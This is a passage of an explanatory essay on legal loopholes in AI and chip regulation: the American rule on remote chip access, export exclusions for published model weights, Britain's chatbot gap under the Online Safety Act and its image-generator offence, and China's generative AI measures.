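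That is far from the everyday meaning of "transfer", but closer to its meaning in export regulations, which already treat a change of end use within a country as a transfer. The term fits less well for data centres that were serving Chinese customers before the rule, because their use hasn't changed and it is hard to say what they have transferred. BIS tells them to get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". This threatens their next shipment of chips, which suggests that BIS wasn't confident it could call the existing service a violation. Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements were lawful. Any company accused over those years would presumably cite the 2009 opinion in its defence.

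The threshold for significant computing power is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores roughly 989 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s.

A customer just below the threshold would have a peak of 7.5×10¹⁷ 16-bit operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, a common rate for training, they would take a little over a year to reach the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. So the threshold would considerably slow a developer of large models, but would still allow plenty of fine-tuning and training of smaller models.

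BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", which work together as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between connected buildings. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

It is unclear whether the rule can ever cover an API customer. The rule refers to "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and BIS says it is concerned about running advanced models as well as training them. A Chinese company that sends millions of requests a day to a model in Singapore is indirectly using a lot of computing power. But it is buying answers rather than the use of particular chips, so a threshold based on chip performance doesn't fit well.

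A more definite gap remains inside the United States. All three verbs concern items that leave the country or are already abroad, and the rule targets overseas data centres. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia that have never left the country, apparently no export, reexport or in-country transfer takes place, so the new condition would not apply. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that case, which is one good reason for Congress to pass it even now.

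That might happen soon. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding several chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the measures included language on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres. Congress had not yet passed the bill. The November rule had been in force since 19 November and was open for public comment until January 2027.

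### Export rules for published weights

Rented chips were a controlled item, but no verb in BIS's regulations covered renting them. For model weights, the verb "export" does cover open-weight release, because BIS considers it an export to send a file abroad or let people abroad download it. The regulations still don't restrict open-weight release, because of an exclusion.

Under the Export Administration Regulations, "published" technology and software are generally not subject to export controls. Publishing means making something available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and the regulations expressly include posting it on a website that anyone can visit. A company that uploads weights to Hugging Face for anyone to download and share has published them. If the company instead sends the weights privately to one customer in Singapore, it may need to check the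 export rules first.

This exclusion is sensible because controls on information that everybody already has would achieve little and would interfere with ordinary science and free speech. But it was not designed for a file that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Someone who reads a published description of a machine still has to build the machine, while such a file works as soon as someone loads it onto a computer.

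Some developers might not meet the condition about further dissemination. If a licence lets people download a model but forbids them to share it, the developer has a weaker claim to have published it. The AI Act's open-source exemption also requires developers to let people redistribute the model. In both systems, a developer can reduce its legal duties by giving up more control over the model.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced its first control on model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied the control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ training operations, the figure California later used to define a frontier model. BIS also extended the control to some weights produced abroad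 with American technology.

The rule did not cover open weights, so a developer might need a licence to put a copy of its best model on a cloud host's servers in another country, but not to release the weights to the whole world. BIS presumably expected that few companies would give away such an expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence. The control on weights did not cover API access either, if BIS applied its usual view that no export takes place when the customer receives no code.

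The control never had any practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the category for model weights. American export law now has no category specifically for the weights of advanced models, open or closed, although restrictions on particular users and purposes can still apply to an unpublished copy.

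The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the conduct that American export controls cover, but it wouldn't bring published weights under those controls. The Act defines remote access by reference to items within American export jurisdiction, and the regulations exclude published material from that jurisdiction.

### Chatbots under Britain's Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 attaches its main duties to kinds of service instead of verbs. It covers search services, sites that publish pornography, and user-to-user services, where one person can encounter what another has generated, uploaded or shared. Parliament was thinking mostly of social networks and search engines.

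Under exclusive construction, applied here to nouns, a chatbot that answers one person at a time can fall outside all three categories. No other user sees the conversation, and if the chatbot doesn't search the web, it isn't a search service. Before the problem became widely known, Ofcom, the regulator, had explained that a chatbot would be covered if it let users share its output with each other or searched several websites.

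The gap became a national scandal in January 2026, when people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Many did this on X, where Grok posted the images in public replies. Ofcom was able to open an investigation into X because X is a user-to-user service. But Grok also had its own website and app, and Ofcom said that, because of how the Act applies to chatbots, it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by that standalone service.

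So the company's model could make the same picture through two routes, but the regulator had power over only one. This is hard to justify by the Act's purpose. A court guided by that purpose might have tried to include the standalone chatbot, but it would have had to treat a private conversation as a place where users encounter each other's content. No reading of "supply" or "make available" would have helped, because the Act didn't use those words to define the services it covered.

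The government accepted that there was a loophole. In February 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced that all chatbot providers would have to meet the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content. The government's amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, gave ministers the power to change the Act by regulations. This was quicker than designing a full regime for chatbots in the Bill, but it also meant that Parliament was voting for duties whose details it hadn't seen. Under such a power, chatbot companies have no new duties until ministers make the regulations.

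### Britain's offence for image generators

The same Bill dealt with software designed to create images of child sexual abuse. The images were already illegal, but no offence specifically covered possessing or distributing a program for making them. When the government announced the change in February 2025, people were adapting open-weight image models to make such images and sharing the adapted models.

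As introduced, the offence covered making, adapting, possessing, supplying and offering to supply an image generator of this kind, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The list includes "offer" but not "expose", so a defence lawyer could cite *Fisher v Bell* to argue that advertising such a program on a website is only an invitation to treat.

The argument would rarely succeed, because the list also contains "possess", and a person who advertises a program normally has it. The drafters went further than the 1961 amendment, which covered possession only for sale or hire. The newer list also covers hosted access. A court might hesitate to say that someone running a generator as a web service "supplies" it to customers who never receive a copy, but the operator has the program on a server and so possesses it.

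A small version of the 1959 mistake may remain for people who never hold the program. Someone who advertises another person's hosted generator for a commission doesn't make, adapt or possess it, and may not have offered to supply it in the contract-law sense of "offer". The advertiser would be unwise to rely on this, because prosecutors could use the general law on encouraging or assisting a crime. Adding "advertise" or "expose for supply" would have removed the doubt.

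**What counts as a generator?** Because possession is such a broad trigger, protecting innocent people has to depend mostly on how the law defines the object. The Bill covered programs and electronic information made or adapted for creating these images. "Electronic information" should include a bare file of weights, which avoids the argument that a model without an interface isn't yet a system. The EU's 2026 imagery ban leaves room for that argument.

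A person who fine-tunes an image model on abusive images commits the offence, but a hobbyist who downloads a general image model doesn't, because that model isn't made for abuse even if someone can misuse it. A case will be harder if the maker adapted a model for adult pornography and it also produces abusive images of children very easily, since the maker would argue that it wasn't adapted to produce those images.

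Safety researchers have a different problem, because testing whether a model can produce abuse images may require making some, which is itself a crime. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised bodies, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, carry out such tests. An independent researcher without authorisation who finds a suspicious file in a public repository still has good reason not to download it.

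### Services to the public in China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines providers to include those who offer the service through a programmable interface (API). The definition therefore settles whether API access is covered, a question European lawyers have to answer from a recital.

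China's generative AI measures don't cover organisations that develop or use the technology without offering services to the public in China. An earlier draft referred to developing these products as well as using them, and the final version is friendlier to research. The exclusion looks deliberate, so officials have had no gap to admit.

Publishing weights is probably not, by itself, a service to the public. The measures concern services that generate text, images and other content, and a file on a repository generates nothing until someone runs it. Whoever downloads the weights and opens a chatbot to the public is the provider. An official could argue for a broader reading because the word "including" doesn't make APIs the only other route, and a free download is offered to the public in every ordinary sense. But the express exclusion for developers makes that reading difficult.

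The question matters less in practice because a Chinese developer of any size usually also offers a chatbot or an API. China also regulates published models indirectly. A 2024 technical standard calls for companies that build a public service on someone else's foundation model to use one filed with the authorities. A developer can publish an unfiled model, but will have trouble finding respectable Chinese businesses to offer it to the public.

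### Comparing the repairs

| Way of closing the gap | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a verb | "Exposes" in 1961; "remote access" in the American bill | Needs new legislation, and closes only the gap that somebody noticed |
| Name the means of supply | APIs in China's measures | Becomes dated, and may suggest that other means don't count |
| Add a catch-all | "Any other form of access" in the summary of the American bill | Vague, so a poor basis for punishment |
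| Start at possession or development | Britain's image-generator offence; American state laws | Can catch researchers and hobbyists |
| Put a new condition on an act already listed | The American rule of November 2026 | Has no hold on people who don't need the listed act |
| Issue guidance | The European Commission's 2025 guidelines | Quick, but can't create a duty |
| Let officials extend the law later | The Online Safety Act amendment | Nobody knows the scope until officials use the power |

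Adding a verb gives people the clearest warning, so it suits criminal law. It can also weaken older statutes that lack the new verb, because the omission starts to look deliberate. Legislators can reduce this risk by stating that the new words are for the avoidance of doubt, though a judge may still ask why they were needed.

A catch-all is simple to add, but it is least reliable in criminal cases, as *McBoyle* showed. It is more useful to regulators when it lets them issue a rule first, so that companies can read the rule before anyone enforces it. The version of the American bill with "any other form of access" worked that way.

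A law that applies from possession or development avoids the argument about supply. It covers a model whether it is behind an API, in a public repository or on a private laptop. But it also covers people who haven't exposed anyone else to the model. Britain limits this reach by defining the prohibited item narrowly, and the American states do so by setting very high thresholds for computing power. Without either limit, a possession offence for AI models would seriously threaten academics, who routinely download models to find out what is wrong with them.

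Guidance deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The American chip gap began as guidance, and when an agency publishes a narrow reading, it creates businesses that depend on that reading. Guidance does let an agency tell companies quickly how it reads an unclear verb.

These cases best illustrate how long it can take to repair a law's wording. Parliament fixed the flick-knife Act about seven months after Bell's acquittal. The United States took four years from its first major chip controls to issue a rule on renting, and Congress was still working on the verb. People had seen the problem, but Nvidia and the cloud companies had a great deal of money at stake, whereas nobody in 1961 was lobbying for the right to display flick knives in shop windows.
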